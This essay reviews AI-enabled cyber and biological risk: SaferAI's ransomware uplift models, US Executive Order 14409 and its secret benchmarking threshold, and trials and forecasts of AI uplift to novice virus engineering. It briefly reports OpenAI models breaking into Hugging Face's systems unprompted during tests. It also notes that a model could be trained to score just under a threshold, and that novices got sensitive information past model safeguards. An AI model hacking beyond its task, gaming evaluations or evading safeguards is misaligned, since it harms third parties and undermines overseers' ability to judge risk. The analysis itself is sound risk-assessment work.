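The last row is only a rough guide because it multiplies the most likely values and keeps the number of attempts at its baseline. The team calculated its own totals by sampling the full distributions, which have long tails towards low values for several attack steps and towards high values for the number of gangs.

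The human experts' estimates of uplift were well above the language model's at both levels of AI capability, and the gap could exceed a factor of ten. That gap is larger than the difference between late-2025 AI and saturation in the table, and it is a reason to be wary of the estimates for the eight scenarios that had no human panel.

Uncertainty grew with capability, as the experts disagreed more when the benchmark tasks were harder. They disagreed most about quantities. Their estimates of total damage were so skewed by a minority of very bad outcomes that more than three-quarters of the simulated outcomes fell below the mean. A single expected figure does not show this skew, and Murray and colleagues suggest that officials may prefer to know the probability that damage will exceed a given amount.

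AI also changes which steps of an attack are most likely to fail. Without AI, gangs fail more often at gaining administrator rights on a machine than at spreading from it to the rest of the network. With late-2025 AI the order reverses, because AI helps a lot with the first task and little with the second. Getting into the company is the second most likely point of failure in both cases, but it ranks lower at saturation. A company that bases its defence budget on past attacks could therefore spend money on a step that AI is about to make easy.

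Estimated damage responded much more to BountyBench scores than to Cybench scores. BountyBench tasks are harder and closer to real attacks, so they may have given the experts more useful information. The five BountyBench tasks the experts saw may also have covered a wider range of difficulty. The team may have contributed to the difference too, by tying both the number of gangs and the number of attempts to BountyBench. The result is a good reason to fund more realistic tests, but a weaker reason to base a capability threshold on BountyBench.

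### Many narrow questions or one broad one

One critic of the models doubted that breaking an attack into steps was worth the effort. In an online exchange with Jakub Krys, a member of the team, the critic suggested describing a new AI system to experts in detail and asking them how much damage it would do in a year. The critic argued that benchmark scores are little help in judging a system such as Claude Mythos Preview, and that experts estimating the total can allow for factors the formula omits. For instance, very profitable attacks will attract more criminals, while mounting losses will lead companies to improve their defences and may lead governments to intervene.

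The critic also distrusted the agreement experts reach on narrow questions. If experts agree on every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together. A fixed formula hides that disagreement because the organisers have already chosen how to combine the steps.

Krys replied that experts had told the team they found narrow questions easier to reason about. With a broad question, each person may have a different attack in mind, so the organisers cannot tell whether answers differ because of the evidence or the scenario. Krys also cited older studies in which breaking a question down had improved people's estimates, but said they might not apply to this kind of model. A total alone also does not show where the risk comes from, which people need to know when choosing between defences. Krys accepted that two benchmarks were too few and that the models' biggest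 drawback was probably that they are static. The team hopes to use both methods and check one against the other, but has lacked the time and money.

In a later study with broader questions, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) asked experts to suppose that frontier AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write elite-level exploits. Under this assumption, the experts' median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would do $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Halstead and Righetti take this as an initial case for AI companies to test for the capability, but the experts disagreed about which release and safeguard policies would reduce the risk most.

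On present evidence, the critic has the better argument about the total, because the step-by-step formula leaves out reactions that could greatly change the answer and nobody has shown that its totals are more accurate. Krys has the better argument about choosing defences, because the answer to a broad question doesn't show which step to intervene at. A direct comparison of the two methods would require trying both on the same scenario and checking the answers against what happened later.

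### Independence, defences and validation

The formula multiplies factors that may rise and fall together. Suppose, as another invented example, that two steps each have a chance of success of either 0.2 or 0.8, with both values equally likely. If the steps are unrelated, the chance of succeeding at both averages 0.25. If a capable AI system helps with both, so that their chances are either both high or both low, the average is 0.34. Treating the steps as unrelated in that case is the same kind of mistake as overlooking a power supply that two reactor cooling systems share.

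The SaferAI models avoid part of this error. The experts judged each step on the assumption that the previous one had succeeded, and the steps depend on AI capability through the benchmarks. But the models leave out many other dependencies, such as the link between profits and the number of attacks. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that the work of modelling such links grows quickly as factors are added. Five factors have ten possible pairs, and ten have 45. Estimating a link badly could do more harm than leaving it out.

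The models also hold defences constant while attackers improve. Murray and colleagues justify this by saying that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders, which may be true of a small firm with no security staff. This is less convincing for a large bank, and harder to defend over longer forecasts. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes a different Bayesian network that includes defensive measures and is meant to estimate whether a threat has crossed a set level of risk. But its structure cannot directly represent attackers and defenders reacting to each other, and it needs far more probabilities as it grows. An event with ten yes-or-no causes can require a separate probability for each of 1,024 combinations.

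Nobody has yet tested the nine models against records of real incidents, which will be difficult. Victims hide attacks, criminals do not publish their failures, and databases of software flaws rarely record whether AI helped to exploit them. Jackson and colleagues add that as AI becomes a normal part of attackers' work, there will be no new data on attacks made without it. They suggest testing individual steps of the models. Researchers could give an AI system to some novice hackers but not others, then compare the difference in their success with the model's estimate for that step.

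The baseline is easier to improve. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) narrowed estimates of worldwide cybercrime losses that had differed by several orders of magnitude. A March 2026 update also calculated how much uplift from AI would add $1 billion or $10 billion to those losses. Officials who don't know the true uplift can still judge whether that amount seems likely.

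Even a well-tested baseline provides little information about attacks far larger than any on record. The SaferAI scenario for a multi-state utility cuts off about a million customers. Van der Merwe (2026), in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, considers an attack that does $100 billion of damage, which would require a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is four orders of magnitude more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused. Van der Merwe finds no single narrow technical bottleneck to such an attack, so one hacking test would give poor warning of it.

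### Decisions the models can support

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions without further validation, but think the results can help to rank risks and defences. Jackson and colleagues, who include members of SaferAI, make a similar distinction. Someone choosing which defence to fund first needs only the right ranking, and two models can produce the same ranking even if their dollar estimates of the damage differ widely. A regulator enforcing a risk threshold needs a cautious upper estimate, but the total for the nine scenarios is closer to a lower estimate because it leaves out many other attacks.

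The models are therefore already useful for directing research towards tests of deception and of movement through a network, controlled trials with novice hackers, and better incident records. They could also help a government choose which defences to subsidise for small firms. In the ransomware baseline, the final step of encrypting the victim's files and preventing recovery succeeds 80% of the time, partly because so many backups fail. If better backups halved that chance, the model's expected damage would also halve, with or without AI. The true effect would be smaller, since a gang that has already stolen the data can still demand money for it.

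The case for regulating AI developers is much weaker, because the models omit the factor that regulation would change most directly, which is an attacker's chance of gaining access to an AI system's dangerous abilities. The models assume that attackers already have full use of those abilities, either because they have defeated the system's safeguards or because they run a modified version of an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download. Murray and colleagues say they could add the missing factor, but until someone does, the models cannot be used to estimate how much damage stronger safeguards would prevent. Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers should eventually do the modelling, independent experts should audit it, and regulators should compare the results with a risk threshold set in advance, but these first models cannot support that comparison.

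A government would also have to keep the models up to date. Most participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted models to be revised after events such as the release of a much more capable AI system or the discovery of a new kind of attack, not just on a fixed schedule. If each scenario takes a panel eight weeks, officials would need to recruit the experts before such an event, or the revised estimate might arrive too late to inform the decision.

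## The US executive order that followed Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to selected organisations rather than the public, so that they could look for flaws and repair them first.

The White House took about two months to respond. An executive order came only after months of debate inside the administration, according to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*. President Trump abandoned a planned signing on 21 May. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website and a weak source for this detail, said the abandoned draft required a 90-day government review before release. If that is right, the order Trump signed on 2 June made the review voluntary and shortened it from 90 days to 30.

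### How the order works

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), partly concerns defence against cyberattacks. In it, Trump gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening federal computer systems, to help organisations such as rural hospitals and local utilities get better security tools, and to form a clearinghouse for software flaws.

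The order's section on AI models gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified process for benchmarking "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides whether a model has reached the threshold after consulting other officials. Officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see its model's result.

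The next steps are voluntary for developers. A developer can ask whether a model still in development would qualify, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will receive it early. The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, not before public release, as several news reports said. A bank chosen as a trusted partner would therefore get the model only after the government's access period, and the order doesn't set a minimum time for the bank to use it before public release.

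The bar on licensing only prevents officials from reading this part of the order as authority for a mandatory licence or permit. It leaves their powers under other laws intact, and the administration used such powers that same month. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it placed export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect took them off the market until the company had improved their security. A developer deciding whether to volunteer a model therefore knows that officials also have compulsory tools. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider how such measures affect companies' willingness to comply with the order.

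### What officials did by the deadlines, and since

The clearinghouse was due by 2 July. The White House (2026) announced it that month under the name Gold Eagle, with the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) as the main agencies. It said Gold Eagle had begun taking in reports of software flaws from several industries, ranking them and coordinating checks, but did not say how many flaws had been reported or repaired. The Congressional Research Service noted on 9 July that the Treasury had not specifically requested funding for the clearinghouse for fiscal year 2027.

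On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework for reviewing models had been ready by the deadline. The White House would not disclose its contents or say when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Three people told Axios that the White House had no plans to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

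Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from unnamed people who attended briefings. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from several agencies share the review. They want models as close to release as possible, held in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. Forlini reports that officials worked closely with OpenAI before it launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July, so some kind of review had begun before the framework existed.

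On 29 September Trump and leading AI companies signed a broader set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* in November. The deadlines came later. In December Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

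### The threat model in the text

Nobody in the administration has published a threat model for the order, but its provisions imply one.

| Element | What the order covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Foreign adversaries; criminals who use AI to break into computers | AI systems that attack without anyone's instruction |
| Hazard | A model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Help with biological or chemical weapons; the ability to escape human control |
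| Targets | Military and civilian federal systems, hospitals, banks, utilities | Systems in allied countries |
| Harm | Loss of vital services, stolen data, damaged computers | Any estimate of deaths or cost |
| Defences | Faster repairs, early access for defenders, prosecution | Developers' own safeguards against misuse |

The implied chain of events starts when a developer trains a model that is very good at hacking. Criminals or a hostile state use that model or a similar one to find flaws faster than defenders can repair them, and break into systems that people depend on. Early access gives defenders a head start, the clearinghouse speeds up repairs, and the threat of prosecution is meant to deter criminals.

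The outcome depends largely on how fast defenders can repair flaws. In an invented example, a new model can find 900 exploitable flaws in software used by water companies, and programmers can repair ten a day. If defenders get the model 30 days before attackers do, 600 flaws remain when the attacks begin. Doubling the head start to 60 days would leave 300. Tripling the rate of repair with the original 30 days would leave none, provided the water companies installed the patches. OpenAI makes a similar assumption about timing in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period when AI may favour defenders. Yet the order sets no target for the rate of repair and doesn't require anyone to measure it.

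Some of the omissions are defensible. Officials had 60 days, and a narrow order on the hazard that Anthropic had just demonstrated was easier to carry out than one covering every danger. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a continuing shift from AI safety, such as making systems act in line with human values, towards security against threats like cyberattacks. But the omission of unintended behaviour soon mattered. *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the criminal provisions target people who use AI to commit identity fraud, computer crime or wire fraud. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal tests, although nobody had told them to attack the company.

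A review just before release also comes late for dangers of that kind. In October the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, warned that risks were "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself" (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026). The US framework may have some effect inside companies, since Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, interprets the reported limits on employees' access as applying to a developer's own staff during the 30 days. But by then the staff may have been using the model for months.

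The framework also leaves a gap for open-weight models, which the order itself does not exempt. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people who said the vetting would not apply to such models, which did not yet match the best American systems. Nolan points out that this excludes the Chinese releases that worry Washington most. A voluntary American review could do little about those anyway. It could still provide a warning, because a dangerous ability in today's best closed model may appear in an open one some months later. Defenders could use those months to prepare, but only if somebody told them that a model had crossed the threshold.

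### The evidence officials had

Besides Anthropic's own disclosure, officials had the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. It estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate, if the best models could complete one-hour tasks in January 2026, they would reach two-hour tasks in September 2026 and eight-hour tasks in January 2028.

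American officials could also test models themselves. Under earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements did not cover every frontier developer and did not require anyone to publish the results.

All of this concerns what the models can do. The order cites no estimate of how many attackers would get such a system, how often its safeguards fail or how quickly victims install patches, and no baseline for measuring uplift. Classified estimates may exist, but on the public record, the government acted on a demonstrated ability and a plausible account of how attackers would use it. That was enough to justify a clearinghouse and an offer of voluntary testing, which cost little and are easy to reverse.

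### Arguments over a secret threshold

The order requires the benchmarking process to be classified but gives no reason, though there are good ones. A test of hacking skill works best with problems the model has never seen, and published problems tend to end up in training data. The most realistic problems might involve unrepaired flaws or techniques that the NSA itself uses. A developer that knew the exact threshold could also train a model to score just below it.

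Critics from different political camps still object. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, argued that designation "isn't voluntary at all" because a company can decline the programme but cannot see or contest the benchmark behind the label (Breaking Defense, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute considered it a de facto licensing system. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill to create a civilian-led alternative, wants oversight to take place where people can question it.

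Competition is another concern. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September a coalition of groups from left and right was calling for publication, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Smaller companies told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved".

The secrecy hampers threat modelling mainly because outsiders cannot find mistakes. They cannot tell whether a high benchmark score correlates with success against real targets, whether the threshold is sensible, or whether officials have changed it. Critics of the 1975 reactor study, by contrast, could see its formulas. A secret threshold is also a poor trigger for action by anyone outside the process. A water company has no reason to bring its repairs forward if it doesn't know that a model has crossed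 the threshold.

The arguments for secrecy are much stronger for the test problems than for the reasoning behind the threshold. Officials could publish the types of attack they test for, the real-world ability the threshold is meant to represent and the number of models designated so far, while keeping the problems secret. Reviewers with security clearances could check the rest and report whether the method was sound. Publishing this information might help a few developers avoid designation, but it would also let defenders plan.

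The amount of checking needed depends on the consequences of designation. Under the order alone, a mistaken designation does a developer little harm, since the developer can decline to take part. The harm would be much greater if the same test were used to decide on export controls.

### A public hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy proposal from November 2026, takes a more open approach. NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would draw up a common scale of AI hazards and publish it within six months. Each level would have required safeguards, as official nuclear facility categories and laboratory biosafety levels do.

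| | Executive Order 14409 | Proposed hazard scale |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Cyberattacks | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control |
| Criteria | Classified benchmark and threshold | Published levels, tested against real incidents |
| Result of a high rating | Developer may offer early access | Stronger safeguards become mandatory |
| Timing of outside checks | Shortly before release | During development, by federal examiners inside the company |

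The proposal also calls for independent testing of AI used in high-risk military and intelligence work, and for penalties on companies that knowingly hide serious risks. Its examiners would work for the government, unlike the auditors that companies are to hire under the September accord.

The scale would fill the largest gaps in the order's coverage, and it specifies what a rating leads to. But it would require much more modelling than the comparison with nuclear facilities suggests. Nuclear hazard categories depend largely on how much radioactive material a building holds and what would happen if it escaped, and AI has no comparable quantity to measure. To place a model that helps with hacking on the same level as one that helps with biology, officials would need risk models for both to estimate the harm each could lead to. Testing the levels against real incidents would help with common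 cyberattacks, but much less with catastrophes that have never happened.

A model's hazard level would also stay the same even if software companies fixed most of the flaws it could exploit. The six months allowed for drafting the scale is a fairly long time in this field. If the trend measured in 2025 continued, the cyber tasks that models can complete would be about 70% longer by the time the scale appeared.

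Officials could rate models with classified test problems and still publish the scale's levels and the safeguards.

### The case for acting before Mythos

The Congressional Research Service notes that President Biden's October 2023 order on AI safety contained some tasks similar to those in Executive Order 14409. Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, more than sixteen months before the new one. His decision to rescind it was part of a wider rejection of the previous administration's rules, so a better threat model might not have changed it.

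For the defensive measures, though, the evidence of December 2025 was probably enough. Suppose that models could then complete one-hour hacking tasks, that officials expected serious trouble once they reached eight hours, and that a programme to speed up repairs at local utilities would take 18 months to work. Those numbers are invented, but the pace of one doubling every eight months is not. At that pace, the three doublings from one hour to eight would take 24 months, so officials would have to start within six months. If progress were twice as fast, the doublings would take 12 months and officials would already be six months late. Since faster repairs also help against ordinary criminals, an official unsure which pace was right would lose little by starting at once.

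The case for an earlier mandatory review is much weaker. SaferAI's risk models, published that same month, could not be used to show how much damage a review would prevent. Voluntary testing was already under way at some companies. It would have been reasonable to extend that testing to the other companies and agree in advance what officials would do if an AI model passed a stated level.

The April demonstration probably persuaded people whom a trend line had not. The government also had some time to respond, because Anthropic had restricted access to the model. If the first developer to reach that level of capability had instead published its model's weights, attackers and defenders would have got the model on the same day, and an order signed two months later could not have given anyone a head start.

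## Estimating how far AI raises the risk of biological attack

The June executive order left out biological weapons. A threat model for them is much harder to fill in than one for hacking. SaferAI could start its ransomware estimate from records of real gangs, victims and payments. No lone attacker is known to have engineered a virus and started an epidemic, so analysts have no comparable records. They have to estimate each step separately, using evidence from related events and expert judgement.

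### A small change to a rare event

For policy purposes, five factors make up the risk:

expected deaths a year = people with intent × attempts per person × share of attempts that safeguards miss × chance of success × deaths per success

In an invented example, 100 people worldwide want to cause an epidemic, and each has a 2% chance of trying in any year. Safeguards such as police work and checks by suppliers stop half of the attempts. Of the rest, 0.1% succeed, and each success kills two million people. That comes to 2,000 expected deaths a year. If AI raises the chance of success by half a percentage point, to 0.6%, expected deaths rise to 12,000 a year.

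The number of people with intent is a guess, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

| People with intent | Expected deaths a year without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 12,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 120,000 | 100,000 |

AI multiplies the risk by six in every row, but the result varies a hundredfold from the top row to the bottom. As with the cyber models, this uncertainty matters to an official setting a budget but not to one who only has to rank two safeguards. Stopping half of the attempts that now get through would save 600 lives a year in the top row and 60,000 in the bottom one.

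In the middle row, the chance of going 20 years without a successful attack is 98% without AI and 89% with it, so waiting two decades and seeing no successful attack would be very weak evidence about whether AI had raised the risk.

### A model of lone attackers

Righetti (2025) put numbers into a model of this kind in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a paper for the research organisation GovAI. The model covers individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic, and leaves out states and weapons that do not spread from person to person. Righetti based the numbers on past bioterrorism cases, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with specialists.

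The model has two capability thresholds. An AI system reaches the first if a randomised trial shows that it enables a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus of a given complexity, and the second if an expert panel judges that it helps people write satisfactory attack plans. Righetti estimated the risk before and after AI reaches both thresholds, assuming no new safeguards. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates.

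| | Baseline (90% range) | Both thresholds passed (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Annual chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

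Righetti values the increase of 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion a year. A third capability, help with discovering new viruses, could bring expected deaths to 50,000. The reviewers' central estimates are fairly close to Righetti's, but the ranges are so wide that the top of the baseline range (1.4%) is above the central estimate with AI (1.0%). The central estimates are medians, and the averages would be higher, as in the ransomware model.

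In the model, AI raises the number of people able to engineer a virus and carry out an attack from 89,000 to 981,000, an elevenfold increase. The annual risk rises only about sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people do not have doctorates in laboratory biology and Righetti assumes that such people are much less likely to try. But Righetti also assumes that AI doubles the rate at which they try, and this assumption deserves more attention than it is likely to get. On the model's rounded inputs, dropping it would cut the estimated risk with AI by more than 40%, and no laboratory trial can test it because it concerns what people want to do.

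Righetti acknowledges that experts using similar models have reached very different conclusions before, for example about nuclear terrorism. The model is mainly useful for showing where experts disagree. It also replaces a vague question about test scores with the question of whether AI enables more people to do the work, which researchers can partly answer in a laboratory.

### The trial of 153 novices

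Active Site, a non-profit, made the largest attempt to answer this question in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. (Righetti was a senior author.) They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

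Three of the tasks formed the core of the process. Five people (6.6%) in the internet group completed all three, compared with four (5.2%) in the AI group. The difference was not statistically significant.

There were signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

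The result is good evidence against a very large uplift from mid-2025 models for people like these, but weak evidence against a moderate one. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. A standard calculation suggests that a trial with an 80% chance of detecting it would need more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had.

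The trial also did not require participants to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through to the end. It included no experienced scientists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. This omission matters because Righetti's model treats people with relevant doctorates as about ten times as likely to try as other science graduates. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September, in which scientists used Claude for worrying biological research.

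*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports what RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found about one of the core tasks when they reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials for the task but only 12 succeeded, which made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, roughly double the 21% implied by the earlier count.

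Much of the difficulty arose before participants needed laboratory skill, at a stage where the models often gave bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. If all 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory, but it is still a reason not to apply the 2025 result to the models of late 2026.

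AI already helps novices substantially with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of biology problems relevant to security. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. Nearly 90% of the participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, so threat modellers should not assume that safeguards stop every request.

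SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) warn in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* against relying on attackers' lack of practical know-how, because they think the simplest forms of misuse require only basic laboratory skills. But only nine of the 153 novices completed the three core tasks, even with the materials laid out for them, so inexperience was a real barrier in 2025. We don't yet know how much of that barrier better advice can remove, and only another trial is likely to tell us.

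### What forecasters made of it

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it, both far too high. Virologists were the least accurate, forecasting 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were the most accurate, forecasting 8% and 16%.

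The same people estimated the chance that humans would accidentally or deliberately cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. A quarter of them put it at 0.005% or lower and a quarter at 1% or higher, at least a 200-fold difference. After they saw the trial's results, the median fell to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it.

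The forecasters also estimated the risk under a hypothetical result. If a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would roughly double the risk, since an attack requires more than laboratory skill. They did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial. Parry and colleagues point out that AI has outpaced most forecasters' short-term expectations on benchmarks.

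*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, an earlier survey of 46 experts and 22 general forecasters, gives more alarming estimates. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on questions of that kind, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Experts had taken such a score as a sign of much greater danger, but o3 was one of the models available in the novice trial, where beginners did not achieve clear success in the lab.

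### Where OpenAI and Anthropic draw the line

OpenAI and Anthropic each have two biological capability thresholds, one for known weapons and one for new ones. The table paraphrases the thresholds from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | "High": gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats | CB-1: could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon |
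| Upper threshold | "Critical": enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process without human intervention | CB-2: could functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons |

The lower thresholds are similar, and neither includes a number. A critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that OpenAI's could mean enabling anywhere from 0.01% of novices to all of them. Among the 20 million science and engineering graduates in Righetti's model, 0.01% is 2,000 people and 10% is two million. A regulator could not estimate risk from a threshold that could mean either.

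OpenAI's and Anthropic's upper thresholds differ more. A model that helped an expert team finish a new weapon could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's, because the team would still supply the rare expertise. Anthropic changed its wording in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic called the change a clarification. The new wording is more precise but also appears harder for a model to meet.

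In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 put that model at CB-1 but not CB-2. The company found it only modestly different from Mythos 5.1, with several of the same weaknesses, which limited how well it could stand in for scarce experts. In November, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not reach CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the evidence. Specialists used the model to write reports in two test scenarios, and 13 of 16 participants in one and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model repeatedly overestimated how new its ideas were.

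Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, agreed with the decision but wanted to know what score would have changed it, and doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance. This is a serious problem for a government, because the time saved nearly doubled between two models released within two months of each other, and outsiders cannot tell how much more it would have to rise to change the decision. A threshold that depends on the developer's overall judgement may work for the developer, but it is a poor basis for deciding when a government should act.

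The CB-1 finding already affects who can use which model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that general users get Fable, a version with strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. The company adopted these precautions without a randomised trial showing that novices with a 2026 model can make a weapon. That is reasonable for a measure it can reverse in a day, but a statute would need stronger evidence.

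### Which actions the evidence supports

The case for DNA synthesis screening depends least on evidence about AI. Companies that make DNA to order check their customers and look for suspicious requests, which creates an obstacle whether the buyer's plan came from an AI model, a textbook or a colleague. The forecasters in the earlier survey also considered scenarios in which AI enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make a complex virus. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the experts expected the risk to fall back close to the baseline if major economies required screening and frontier models also had to be closed-weight, with safeguards against misuse. Gounder points to gaps in American rules on both DNA screening and risky research.

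Many specialists think such defences are worth building whatever the size of the uplift. Experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists in January thought uplift was hard to measure, but many were confident that they could reduce the risk meaningfully now (FAS, 2026). Righetti's figures, which allow a rough check, put the baseline without AI at 2,000 expected deaths a year, or about $17 billion at Righetti's valuation. If worldwide screening cost $200 million a year and cut that risk by 5% (both numbers are invented), it would prevent deaths valued at about $830 million a year, roughly four times its cost. At the bottom of Righetti's range, 146 deaths a year, the benefit would be only about $60 million, which is less than the cost. Screening could therefore be worth funding even if AI provided no uplift, but that depends on the baseline risk.

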